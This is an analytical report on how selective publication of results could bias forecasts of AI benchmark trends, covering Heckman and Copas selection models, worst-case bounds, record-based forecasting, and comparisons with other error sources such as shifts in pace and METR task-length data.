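The date can't replace sample size in a benchmark trend, because there is no reason to expect selection to disappear in later years. The number of test questions is a closer substitute. If a system's true accuracy is 80%, luck in the choice of questions gives its score a standard deviation of 5.7 points on a 50-question test and 1.8 points on a 500-question test. But all scores on a benchmark normally come from the same number of questions, so a forecaster would have to compare different benchmarks. A longer test also reduces only luck, so a weak method will still score badly and its developers may still decide not to publish.

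A better substitute would be scores that are published whatever the result, such as those from an outside tester who runs every released model. These would show the true trend for released models, but not for abandoned projects or private systems.

### Other corrections to AI scores

The number of test questions is central to the correction for luck that Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) propose in *SOTA or Luck?*. They point out that the leading system on a leaderboard is likely to have been lucky as well as good, and they use each system's result on every task to estimate how much luck raised the top score. For SWE-bench Verified, with 173 systems and 500 tasks, they repeatedly drew random samples of about 270 tasks and ranked the systems again on each sample. They measured how far each sample's winner scored above its own result on all 500 tasks, averaged this excess, and scaled it down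 because the samples were smaller than the full benchmark.

The correction lowered the two tied leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. The benchmark's record score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than this 0.9-point correction. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for the leader ranged from about 0.1 points on a test with 988 tasks to 3.9 points on one with 50.

Xu and colleagues checked their correction by using half of each benchmark's tasks to choose the leader and the other half to measure its score again, which isn't possible for missing papers. The correction cut the leader's average error from 2.4 points to 0.7. But it covers only systems already on the leaderboard, and Xu and colleagues warn that selective reporting can add further bias. They also don't estimate a trend. If luck inflated the leader's score by the same amount every year, it would bias the level of the scores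 but not the trend.

Other researchers work with mostly empty tables of scores. The table in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* began with 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 7.6% of the possible scores were available, with popular models and benchmarks over-represented. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) uses incomplete tables to estimate how benchmarks are related, assuming that scores are missing at random. This means the chance of a score being missing can depend on the reported scores, but not on the missing score itself. In Heckman's model, the same assumption would set ρ to zero.

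As of December 2026, no published estimate of the pace of AI progress appears to use a selection model to correct for unreported scores. Ho and colleagues estimated a trend of 0.55 units a year from 1,324 scores, about 19% of the possible combinations of their 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They fitted their statistical model to the available scores by least squares, with no equation for which scores were missing. They left out systems that developers had heavily tuned for one benchmark, which may reduce some bias. But when a model had several scores from different test settings, they kept the highest, which could make the chosen scores too high.

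## How far could an unknown publication rule move the forecast?

How far an unknown publication rule could move the forecast depends mostly on how many years of scores the forecaster has. Suppose attempts scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and at least a tenth of them are published. A rule that favours high scores could then add up to about one point a year to a trend estimated from ten years of scores, and up to 3.5 points a year to one estimated from three. Both figures come from a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst assumes different publication rules and checks how much the estimated trend changes.

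Statisticians use this approach when they can't estimate the publication rule. Copas and Shi state in *Meta-analysis, funnel plots and sensitivity analysis* (2000) that correcting for publication bias always requires untestable assumptions. Most of the Heckman fits to benchmark scores in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* failed to give a usable estimate.

Even with a record of the unpublished cases, the slope can be hard to estimate. *Minimax Slope Estimation and Support Recovery under Weak Gaussian Selection* (Song, 2026) studies a Heckman-type model with such a record and normally distributed errors. If the chance of publication doesn't depend on the explanatory variable (here, the date), halving the error in the slope takes four times as much data. If that dependence and the error correlation may both be weak but nonzero, halving the worst-case error takes eight times as much.

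### The Copas model

The best-known sensitivity analysis based on Heckman's idea comes from meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies of the same question into one average. In the late 1990s the statistician John Copas wrote the problem as two equations. The first describes a study's result y:

y = μ + h + s × ε

Here μ is the average effect that the analyst wants, h is the amount by which this study's true effect differs from the average, and s is the study's standard error, which is smaller in larger studies. The error ε is the study's luck. The second equation describes publication:

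Z = γ₀ + γ₁/s + δ

The study is published if Z is greater than zero. Both ε and δ are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is ρ. The sum γ₀ + γ₁/s corresponds to Heckman's selection index, and a study with standard error s is published with probability Φ(γ₀ + γ₁/s). If γ₁ is positive, larger studies are more likely to be published.

In this model, the size of a study affects publication but not the average effect, so it serves partly as an instrument. If small studies report larger effects than big ones, selection can account for the difference. But the data contain only published studies, and analysts have found it hard to estimate γ₀, γ₁ and ρ together. They therefore fix γ₀ and γ₁ at many pairs of values and, for each pair, fit μ, ρ and the spread of h to the data.

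*copas* (Carpenter, Rücker and Schwarzer, 2009) describes software that does this for 400 pairs by default. Its example combines nine trials of phenobarbital, a drug given to mothers to prevent brain haemorrhage in premature babies. With no selection, the drug appears to halve the odds of a haemorrhage (an odds ratio of 0.50). If the least precise trial has a 67% chance of publication, the ratio rises to 0.61. At 45% it is 0.74, and the 95% interval just includes 1, the value for no effect.

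The software also tests whether small trials still report suspiciously large effects after each correction. In the example, this pattern disappears only when the publication chance falls to 37%. The odds ratio is then 0.83, and the model implies about nine unpublished trials. The two largest trials, which were also of higher quality, found no benefit.

A benchmark forecaster could replace μ with a trend, a + b × t, and fit it for each pair of selection parameters. But s hardly varies within one benchmark, so the forecaster could not compare small and large studies, and that comparison provides most of the evidence about ρ. The forecaster would therefore have to try a range of values for ρ too, and report a trend for each combination of ρ and the selection parameters.

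### How well does the Copas model work?

Carpenter, Schwarzer and colleagues (2009) provide the main evidence for the Copas selection model in *Empirical evaluation showed that the Copas selection model provided a useful summary*. They applied it to 157 medical meta-analyses, following a protocol set in advance, and could interpret the results clearly in about 80%. The share was higher among the 22 with evidence of selection. Some of the failures occurred where there was no sign of selection, so the data had no selection pattern for the model to fit.

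Nobody knew the true effects in these meta-analyses, so a clear result could still be wrong. *Copas' method is sensitive to different mechanisms of publication bias* (Almalik, Zhan and van den Heuvel, 2020) checked correctness using simulated trials with a true effect of −0.5. Each meta-analysis began with 30 trials, and about 70% of them were published under different publication rules.

The table gives coverage, the percentage of 95% intervals that contained the true effect. A method that worked perfectly would score 95%.

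| Publication rule | Same true effect in every trial | Effects vary moderately | Effects vary more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copas's own rule, ρ = 0.9 | 92.2% | 85.8% | 87.7% |
| Favours statistically significant results | 92.4% | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Depends on the standardized effect | 68.1% | 52.1% | 48.0% |

Under the rule based on the standardized effect, which is a trial's result divided by its standard error, the corrected estimates were on average about twice the true effect when all trials shared it and three times the true effect when effects varied most. The method worked well under the significance rule, so it can still work when some of its assumptions are wrong. But the rule under which it failed is probably closer to benchmark publishing, where a higher score steadily improves a team's chances of publication.

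This experiment tested the single corrected estimate that the software recommends. McShane, Böckenholt and Hansen (2016), in *Adjusting for Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis*, argue against relying on such an estimate. In their simulations, flexible selection models did well when the assumed publication rule was about right. But real studies report several related results, authors and editors select results in several stages, and some studies are hard to find. A model detailed enough to include all this would need far more data than most fields have. They recommend trying several rules and looking at the range of estimates.

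They also give the opposing view, that an imperfect correction is better than none, especially with many studies. They accept this in principle but think existing corrections are still too imperfect. Their caution seems right for benchmark trends, because forecasters have fewer scores and know less about the publication rule.

A weakness of sensitivity analysis is that the analyst chooses the publication rules. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) points out that the calculation turns assumptions into a possible bias but doesn't show how plausible they are. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) proposes taking the worst case from data instead, using the lower confidence limit of an estimate based on published significance tests. Forecasters can't easily copy this because most benchmark scores come without such tests.

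### The worst case for a given published share

A forecaster who doesn't know the publication rule can look for the one that would move the forecast most. Copas and Jackson took this worst-case approach in meta-analysis in 2004. Their bound requires an assumed published share p, but no formula for how publication depends on the result.

The derivation is short if all attempts have the same spread. Let k be the number of standard deviations by which an attempt beats the trend, and let each value of k have its own chance of publication. These chances must average p over all attempts. To make the published average as high as possible, the rule should use up its share on the highest values of k, publishing everything above a cut-off and nothing below it. The cut-off that lets through a share p of a normal distribution is −Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative probability.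 The average of k above it is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/p, so the bias can't exceed

B = σ × φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / p

The bound B is the selection term in Heckman's formula, ρσλ, with ρ set to 1. It therefore covers any error correlation, and also publication rules that Heckman's model can't describe, provided the scores are normally distributed before selection. When σ is 4 points and the published share is 10%, B is 7.0 points.

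Because studies in a meta-analysis have different spreads, Copas and Jackson replace σ with the sum of 1/σᵢ divided by the sum of 1/σᵢ². They also assume that larger studies are at least as likely to appear as smaller ones. *Confidence Intervals and P-values for Meta Analysis with Publication Bias* (Henmi, Copas and Eguchi, 2006) extended the bound to include sampling error and applied it to 37 studies of passive smoking, which had a pooled estimate of 23% added risk of lung cancer. Under the worst publication rule, 19 unpublished studies would be enough to make that result statistically insignificant. An earlier analysis with the Copas model had put the number at 28, so choosing a specific formula had made the evidence look more secure.

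The assumption about larger studies can fail. If a treatment has no real effect, a small study may be more likely than a large one to show a big effect by chance. In *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) allow larger study size to raise the chance of publication for some true effects and lower it for others. Their version has no simple formula, so they search by computer for the publication rule that causes the most bias. They then use either the result or the original bound, whichever is wider.

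Hu and colleagues tested both bounds on simulated sets of 25 studies. When publication followed the Copas model and at least 30% of studies were published, the bias exceeded the original bound in fewer than 10% of sets. When publication depended on the standardized effect, the bias exceeded that bound in 49% to 94% of sets. With at least 30% of studies published, the bias exceeded the extended bound in fewer than 10% of sets under either rule, but the extended bound was typically 1.3 to 3.9 times as wide as the original.

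The original bound probably also failed partly because Hu and colleagues used only published studies to estimate how much true effects vary. The formula requires the spread across all studies, and selection makes published results more alike, so the bound comes out too small. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest trying several values for the spread.

For benchmarks, this matters more than the assumption about study size, which has no effect when all attempts have the same spread. If only the top 10% of attempts were published, their scores would have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, compared with 4 for all attempts. A forecaster who put 1.6 into the formula would calculate an upper bound of 2.9 points on the bias, but the true bias would be 7.0.

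The formula is also less reliable for small samples, because it limits the average bias, not the error in one set of results. Williamson and Gamble (2007), in *Application and investigation of a bound for outcome reporting bias*, simulated meta-analyses of five to ten trials, some unpublished. The bound was usually large enough, but it was sometimes much too small when the trials were few and small.

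### From an average to a trend

Copas and Jackson bounded an average. The adaptation to a benchmark trend below is an original calculation, not a published result.

In a mild case, typical scores rise by 3 points a year, σ is 4 points, and the published share falls from 50% to 10% over ten years as publishing becomes more selective. With an error correlation of 0.5, the gap between published scores and the trend grows from 1.6 to 3.5 points, so the published line is too steep by 0.19 points a year. With a correlation of 1, the error doubles to 0.38 points a year. Even a fivefold fall in the published share in this case adds at most 13% to the apparent speed of progress.

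The worst case is a sudden change in the rule. Suppose the published share never drops below p, so the gap g at any date is between 0 and B. The error in the least-squares slope is

Σ(tᵢ − t̄)gᵢ / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where t̄ is the average date. Gaps after the midpoint make the line steeper and gaps before it make the line flatter. The error is therefore greatest if g is 0 until the midpoint and B afterwards. For many scores spread evenly over T years, the average of (t − t̄)g is BT/8 and the average of (t − t̄)² is T²/12. Dividing one by the other gives a maximum slope error of

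1.5 × B / T

The table applies this formula with σ at 4 points.

| Lowest published share | B | Slope error, 3 years of data | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.2 points | 1.60 a year | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 25% | 5.1 points | 2.54 a year | 1.53 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 7.0 points | 3.51 a year | 2.11 | 1.05 |
| 5% | 8.3 points | 4.13 a year | 2.48 | 1.24 |
| 1% | 10.7 points | 5.33 a year | 3.20 | 1.60 |

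If a ten-year series showed a rise of 3 points a year, and at least 10% of attempts were published throughout, the true rise could be anywhere from about 2 to 4 points a year, before counting sampling error. It would be about 2 if selection became stricter halfway through, and about 4 if selection became looser.

The extreme result, an error of 1.05 points a year, is unlikely because it requires publication to be unrelated to scores for the first five years and then suddenly follow a strict cut-off. If the gap grew steadily from 0 to 7 points, the error would be 0.70 points a year.

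The table assumes that selection always favours high scores. If companies' secrecy could also push the published average below the true one, the gap could run from −B to B and every slope error in the table would double. The limit also rises without the assumption that scores are normally distributed. For any distribution with standard deviation σ, the published average can exceed the true one by at most σ√((1 − p)/p), which is 12 points for a 10% share instead of 7.0.

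### When does the typical score reach 80%?

Both level bias and slope bias can shift a forecast date. Suppose the average score across all attempts is 40% in year 0 and rises 3 points a year, so that it reaches 80% after 13.3 years. A forecaster fits a straight line to ten years of published scores and extends it.

| Publication rule | Fitted yearly rise | Line reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| No selection on scores | 3.00 | year 13.3 |
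| Share falls from 50% to 10%, ρ = 0.5 | 3.19 | year 12.0 |
| Share falls from 50% to 10%, ρ = 1 | 3.38 | year 10.9 |
| Gap jumps from 0 to 7 points halfway | 4.05 | year 10.3 |
| Gap drops from 7 points to 0 halfway | 1.95 | year 16.0 |

In the second row, the error is only 0.19 points a year, but the forecast is 1.3 years too early. By year 10, the published line is already 3.5 points too high, which is more than a year's progress.

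The rule that moves the forecast date most is slightly different from the one that distorts the slope most. If the jump came after about three and a half years instead of five, the line would be a little less steep but higher overall, and the forecast would be year 10.2.

These errors apply to forecasts of typical attempts, not of the published record.

### Why short series are the most exposed

A publication rule can shift scores by only a limited amount, however long the shift takes, so the same shift adds more per year in a short series. If the published share fell from 50% to 10% in three years instead of ten, even the mild case with a correlation of 0.5 would add 0.64 points a year, over three times as much.

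Suppose the forecaster in the last example had only the scores from years 7 to 10. If the gap jumped from 0 to 7 points halfway through, the fitted line would rise by 6.5 points a year and reach 80% in year 10.2. If the gap instead dropped from 7 points to 0, the line would slope slightly downwards and never reach 80%.

Collecting more papers from the same three years wouldn't reduce the maximum bias, which depends on the length of the series and not on the number of scores, unless there are very few. With only four scores, spaced a year apart from the start of the period to the end, the maximum would be 2.8 points a year instead of 3.5, but sampling error would be much larger.

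Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis for publication bias in meta‐analyses*, ask how strong selection would have to be to explain away a result. They measure selection by how many times more likely a positive, statistically significant finding is to be published than any other. The same question can be asked about a benchmark trend, with selection measured by the share of results published. Even if typical scores weren't rising at all, selection alone could produce an apparent rise of 3 points a year over three years if the published share fell to about 17%. To produce the same yearly rise over ten years, the share would have to fall below one in a million.

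Mathur and VanderWeele also give a simple worst-case estimate that uses only the studies without a positive significant result. A forecaster could do the same by fitting a trend only to published scores that failed to set a record. If publication depended only on whether a score was a record, these scores would be a representative sample of all non-record attempts. The fitted line would fall below the typical attempt's score, but its slope could be too steep or too shallow. This method can't be used with a leaderboard that lists only records.

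### Unpublished scores above the record

The Copas-Jackson bound limits the error in an average, not the error in a forecast of the full frontier. Suppose one company has a private system that scores 30 points above the average of 1,000 attempts and 20 points above the published record. Including it would raise the average by 0.03 points and the frontier by 20.

*Inference for best linear approximations to set identified functions* (2012) describes a related difficulty with quantiles, such as the 90th percentile (the score that 90% of attempts fall below). When some results are missing, the possible range is narrower for central quantiles than for extreme ones. If less than half of the results are available, the data can't give both an upper and a lower limit for any quantile.

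Without further assumptions, every unpublished attempt might have scored higher than every published one. If 60% of attempts are published, the data can therefore give an upper limit for the median, but not for the 90th percentile. An upper limit for the 99th percentile would require at least 99% of attempts to be published, and an upper limit for the best score would require all of them.

Another bound could use the publication delay instead of the published share. Suppose the best score anywhere rises by r points a year, and someone always publishes an equal or better score within L years. The published record then trails the full frontier by at most r × L points. By the same reasoning, changes in the delay can distort the slope by at most 1.5 × r × L / T. If r is 3 points and L is one year, the error is at most 0.45 points a year over ten years and 1.5 points a year over three. The forecaster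 has to get L from outside the published data.

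## Is publication selection the main error in benchmark forecasts?

Publication selection is probably not the main error in forecasts of published records, because changes in the pace of progress and the choice of curve seem to matter more than any publication rule mild enough to be plausible. Nobody has the data to settle the question for forecasts of typical attempts or the full frontier.

### Forecasting records directly

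A forecaster who only wants to predict the next published record can ignore unpublished results and model the published records. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, did this with 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks, taken from Papers with Code up to November 2021. They first tried the idea on speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game as fast as possible, because its record series are much longer.

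They expressed each benchmark score as an error rate and converted it to logits. The size of improvement number t on a benchmark is then

ln(improvement) = α + β × ln(t) + ε

The starting level α differs between benchmarks, but the model assumes that all the α values come from one normal distribution. The estimate of α for a benchmark with only three or four records can therefore also draw on data from the other benchmarks. The estimate of β was −0.573, which means a benchmark's tenth improvement is typically about a quarter as large as its first. The random part ε is so large that the top of a 95% range for the next improvement is about 50 times the bottom.

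To test the model, Erdil and Sevilla held back the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicted its size from the earlier ones. By a measure that gives extra weight to large misses, the model's error was 16.93%, compared with 24.04% for always predicting no improvement. A version in which improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well, at 17.3%.

A forecast of no improvement was an easy baseline to beat. Every held-back result was a record, so it was always wrong. The test also covered only the size of the next record on a benchmark, while most forecasts need its date as well.

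Erdil and Sevilla considered whether repeated sampling could explain the records, with each attempt a random draw from a fixed distribution. If teams made attempts at a constant rate, each wait between records would be about 2.7 times as long as the last. The actual waits were roughly constant or grew slowly. According to the theory of records, rising typical scores or a growing number of attempts could explain this. Erdil and Sevilla point out that an analyst who can freely choose both the distribution and the rate of attempts can fit any series of records. A good forecast of the next record is therefore weak evidence about the attempts behind it.

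### How forecasts for 2025 and 2026 turned out

The AI Digest, a website that runs forecasting surveys, asked people to predict what several benchmark records would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of the 421 participants, most of whom were fairly early in their careers and expected rapid progress.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (expert baseline = 1) | Machine-learning research | 1.1 | 1.13 |
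| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts missed by the most on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Based on the forecasters' written explanations, Epoch AI thinks some of them failed to extend the existing trend, while others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores because these might attract scrutiny. Allowing for publication bias in this way made the second group's forecasts worse.

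FrontierMath had a different reporting problem. Forecasters saw a starting score of about 25% for OpenAI's model o3, which came from OpenAI's own tests, but Epoch AI ran the tests that decided the final result. Epoch AI's best score for o3 was 18.7%. The record rose by about 16 points during the year when measured from OpenAI's figure and by 22 when measured from Epoch AI's.

Forecasts that extended into 2026 did worse. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

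In August 2025 Todd joined a forecasting panel, where he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026. The record was 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but the record had reached 53% a year before that date.

Todd gives two reasons for his misses, and neither involves unpublished results. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often chose a forecast halfway between the older trend and the faster one. He also underestimated how quickly a low score can climb when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, where going from 10% to 20% is the same size step as going from 2% to 4%.

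### Why these misses don't show the direction of publication bias

The many low forecasts don't show that published scores understate progress, because the outcomes used to judge them are also published records. Even a perfect forecast of next year's record could be wrong about the typical attempt.

A forecast's error also reflects both selection bias and any change in the pace of progress. Suppose typical scores rise by 5 points a year, but selection makes the trend in published scores rise by 7. Progress then speeds up, and the record rises by 12 points the next year. A forecaster who extended the published trend would be 5 points too low, even though selection had made the estimated pace too high.

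The forecast errors are also not independent, because the same few models set records on many benchmarks at once. One unexpectedly strong model can therefore make a whole set of forecasts too low. Many forecasters also relied on judgement instead of fitting a line, so their forecasts had no estimated slope that selection could bias.

Testing for bias requires scores that went through different amounts of selection. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes such a test.

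### Comparing the benchmarks that companies report with the rest

Ho and colleagues give every model m a capability C and every benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Models tested on different benchmarks can be compared if results from enough other models link those benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

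On this scale, GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. That gap is about one year's progress at the frontier trend of 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). A gain of 0.55 units would raise a model's score from 50% to 63% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and from 50% to 84% on one with a slope of 3.

If companies reported only the benchmarks on which their models did unusually well, this method would overestimate the models' capabilities. Ho and colleagues checked for this, and for companies training their models to do well on particular benchmarks. They searched the publications of eight developers and divided recent benchmarks into nine on which at least one developer had reported a score and ten on which none had. They estimated each model's capability once from each group. One benchmark had to appear in both groups to keep the units the same, so they repeated the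 comparison with about 20 different choices of that benchmark.

On average, models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that companies report. Ho and colleagues call this a sixth of a year's progress, which fits the faster pace they found after early 2024. At 0.55 units a year, the difference is closer to a fifth of a year's progress, or between two and three months.

They also split the benchmarks at random 100 times for each choice of shared benchmark. Random splits often produced differences as large as the real one, so the real difference is not statistically significant (p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22).

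This result doesn't rule out a substantial bias. Treating the average p-value as a single normal test gives a 95% interval for the difference with an upper end between 0.3 and 0.4 units, or seven to nine months of progress, depending on whether the test was two-sided or one-sided. This calculation is rough, because the tests share most of their data and their average is not a proper p-value, but it suggests that the test could reliably detect only a large difference.

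A constant difference of 0.12 units would bias the level but not the trend. If the difference had grown from zero to 0.12 over the roughly three years of data, it would have added 0.04 units a year, or 7% of the trend. Growth from zero to 0.3 units would have added 0.1 units a year, almost as much as the distance from the trend estimate to either end of its interval.

The test also covers only part of the selection problem. It counts a benchmark as reported if any developer has published a score on it, so it can't detect a company leaving out a bad score on a popular benchmark. It can't separate selective reporting from training for the benchmark, since both would raise the same scores. And it doesn't cover models that companies never released.

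### When the choice of years matters more

Other choices in the same study moved the trend further. The main analysis used only models from 2023 or later, because earlier data were sparse. When Ho and colleagues included the earlier models, the trend fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year (interval 0.37 to 0.46), outside the original interval.

Splitting the series made a bigger difference. The best-fitting line with one bend changed slope in April 2024, from 0.352 units a year to 0.689. A forecaster using only the earlier data would have predicted about half the later rate.

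The acceleration itself is not certain. The method also found accelerations in 38% of artificial data sets that contained none, and the real increase fell just short of the doubling that Ho and colleagues required. However, METR's separate data on task length also suggest an acceleration, with the doubling time falling from about seven months to four.

Ho and colleagues also refitted their model 100 times, leaving out a random set of benchmarks each time. The slope was between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the fits, so the trend didn't depend heavily on any particular benchmark. Epoch AI's capabilities index is built on this method. In November 2026, Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model, which it says gives better-justified uncertainty estimates.

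### When better algorithms change how much compute a company uses

Selection can also distort estimates of why models improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power a model needs to reach a given performance. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) criticised the study out of concern that companies choose how much computing power and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are.

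He simplifies the problem to data alone. A model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, follows

ln(loss) = constant − β × ln(data) − γ × year − β × q

Here q is how much better a company's algorithms are than that year's average. The analyst has no data on q, so must leave it out of the regression. The yearly rate of algorithmic progress is γ/β.

If companies with better algorithms also use more data, the regression attributes gains from algorithms to data. The estimated β is then too high and the estimated rate of progress too low. If those companies use less data, the estimated rate is too high.

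Whitfill proves that the bias in the rate of progress has the opposite sign to the link between data and algorithm quality. The proof assumes that data sets grow over time, that more data helps, that algorithms improve, and that the link is not too strongly negative.

He sees arguments for both a positive and a negative correlation between the quality of a company's algorithms and the amount of data it has. A company with skilled engineers may have both better algorithms and more data. But a company whose algorithms already put it ahead may see no reason to pay for a huge data set.

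To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill simulated results using the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study, with a true rate of 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between algorithm quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns readers not to take the exact figures too seriously, because they depend on his assumption about how much algorithm quality varies between companies.

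Whitfill also makes a tentative estimate from real data. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put β at about 0.37, while the 2024 study estimated about 0.04. Because the rate of algorithmic progress is calculated by dividing by β, the study may have overstated it about ninefold. He calls this a first-pass argument and says the two values could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 study attributed the difference to the scale of the models in its data.

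Whitfill's formula suggests that selection can't explain the whole difference. A bias that pulled β down by 0.33 would also push γ up by 0.33 times the yearly growth in the logarithm of data. The study's estimate of γ was about 0.036 (0.04 times a rate of about 0.9), so the corrected γ would be negative if training data had grown by more than about 12% a year, and it grew much faster than that. A negative γ would mean that algorithms were getting worse.

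Ho and his co-authors do not seem to have replied point by point, but Ho shares the general concern. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he calls existing estimates "incredibly uncertain" and blames limited observational data and dubious statistical assumptions. He still thinks almost all the evidence points to very fast progress. Three months after Whitfill's note, he and Whitfill had written an article together, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, arguing that the debate needed experiments. Whitfill's note had proposed either experiments or an instrument that changes how much computing power companies use without changing their algorithms.

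*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for overestimates. The 2024 study implied that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models to measure what each contributed. These innovations, together with others from the literature, explained a gain of less than 100-fold. Much of the rest seems to come from algorithms whose advantage grows with computing power. An analyst could therefore mistake the effects of growing computing power for a steady stream of new ideas.

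Whitfill's problem matters less for a benchmark forecast than one might expect from these numbers. In his formula, the errors in β and γ cancel exactly if data sets keep growing at their past average rate, so the forecast of total progress is still right. The forecast goes wrong if that growth changes. For example, if data sets stopped growing, a forecaster who attributed too much of past progress to algorithms would expect too little slowdown.

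### Several curves that fit equally well

Sometimes forecasts disagree most because they assume differently shaped trends. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis, fitted four curves to METR's data on task length, and all four matched the past about equally well. The table gives each curve's average predicted date for AI to succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a month, and at tasks that would take 125 years.

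| Growth in ability | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (constant doubling time) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve with a ceiling | almost never | almost never |

Without the S-curve, the forecast dates differ by ten months for the nearer threshold and by more than two and a half years for the farther one. A METR researcher replied that METR had data going back to 2019, which the straight line or a gently bending power law would probably fit better. When the reanalysis added those data, the curves still fitted about equally well, though the early models created a visible kink that no single smooth curve captured.

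The reanalysis also argued that METR's time horizons for 80% success were about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty. METR's researchers disagreed, saying that the shape of their fitted curve already accounts for much of that variation. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got time horizons about twice as long as METR's. The reanalysis treated guessed lengths for tasks that no person had completed as measurements, which may explain part of the gap. Even if the reanalysis is right, its correction would move the forecast dates by only 10 to 20 months, because it changes the level of the trend and not its slope.

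In March 2026 METR published its own list of weaknesses. They are easier to compare when converted to months of progress. At the reanalysis's doubling time of 4.3 months, a factor of two equals 4.3 months of progress.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on recent 50% task lengths | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the test | often a factor of 2 either way | about 4 |
| Using only private tasks, for Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% lower | about 3 |
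| Curve linking task length to success | up to 35% lower | up to 3 |
| Errors in estimated task lengths | about 30% lower, possibly 0 to 60% | about 2, possibly 0 to 6 |

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest of these. It has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Correcting for errors in task length mostly lowered the results of the newest models and barely changed the results of models released before Claude Opus 4.5. If that correction is right, the uncorrected trend is too steep as well as too high at the end.

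### Gaps in the public evidence

Forecasters can't check many of these errors against independent data. For his August 2026 audit, Costa collected public records on 62 AI systems. Only seven had both a training compute estimate and a METR task length. None of the 35 systems with downloadable weights had a METR result, and 19 of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate, including every closed system from 2026.

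Costa argues that these gaps are unlikely to be random, because disclosure depends on the developer and the year. A forecaster who predicts task length from computing power therefore faces a selection problem even when every task length is published. Such data would also make it hard to examine the bias Whitfill describes.

The evidence also comes from few sources. METR's latest set of tasks produced 52 of the 71 measurements that Costa counted, or 73%, so an error in those tasks would affect most of the evidence.

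Even METR's own results are hard to join into one series. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both its old and its new task set. Each doubling of task length on the old set corresponded to about 1.21 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). A trend measured on the new set would therefore look about 21% steeper for the same models. The comparison is small, and it treats the old measurements as exact. Costa also chose the 62 systems for the audit, so the percentages don't describe all AI models.

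### Which errors are largest?

The table gives each error as a percentage of the estimated yearly rise. The publication figures come from the earlier slope-error calculations, in which typical scores rise by 3 points a year and vary by 4 points around the trend. In the worst case, at least 10% of attempts are published. In the mild case, the published share falls from 50% to 10% and the error correlation is 0.5.

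| Source of error | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Publication rule, worst case, 3 years of data | up to 117% | assumed |
| Change of pace in April 2024 | 96% | estimated from data |
| Publication rule, worst case, 10 years of data | up to 35% | assumed |
| Including models from before 2023 | 24% | estimated from data |
| Change in METR's task set | 21% | estimated from data |
| Publication rule, mild case, 3 years of data | 21% | assumed |
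| Gap between reported and unreported benchmarks, growing over 3 years | 7% | partly assumed |
| Publication rule, mild case, 10 years of data | 6% | assumed |

For a short series, the worst publication rule causes the largest error in the table, but it requires a sudden change that is unlikely. Under the mild rule, selection matters about as much as a change in the test and much less than a change in the pace of progress. The table omits the choice of curve because its effect grows with the length of the forecast. For forecasts several years ahead, it is probably one of the largest sources of error.

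The comparison is imperfect because the publication figures describe typical attempts on an imaginary benchmark, while the others describe the best released models. The publication figures would also be smaller percentages on a benchmark where scores rise faster. FrontierMath's record rose by more than 50 points in the first nine months of 2026, so an error of 3.5 points a year would hardly have mattered there, unless attempts varied by much more than 4 points.

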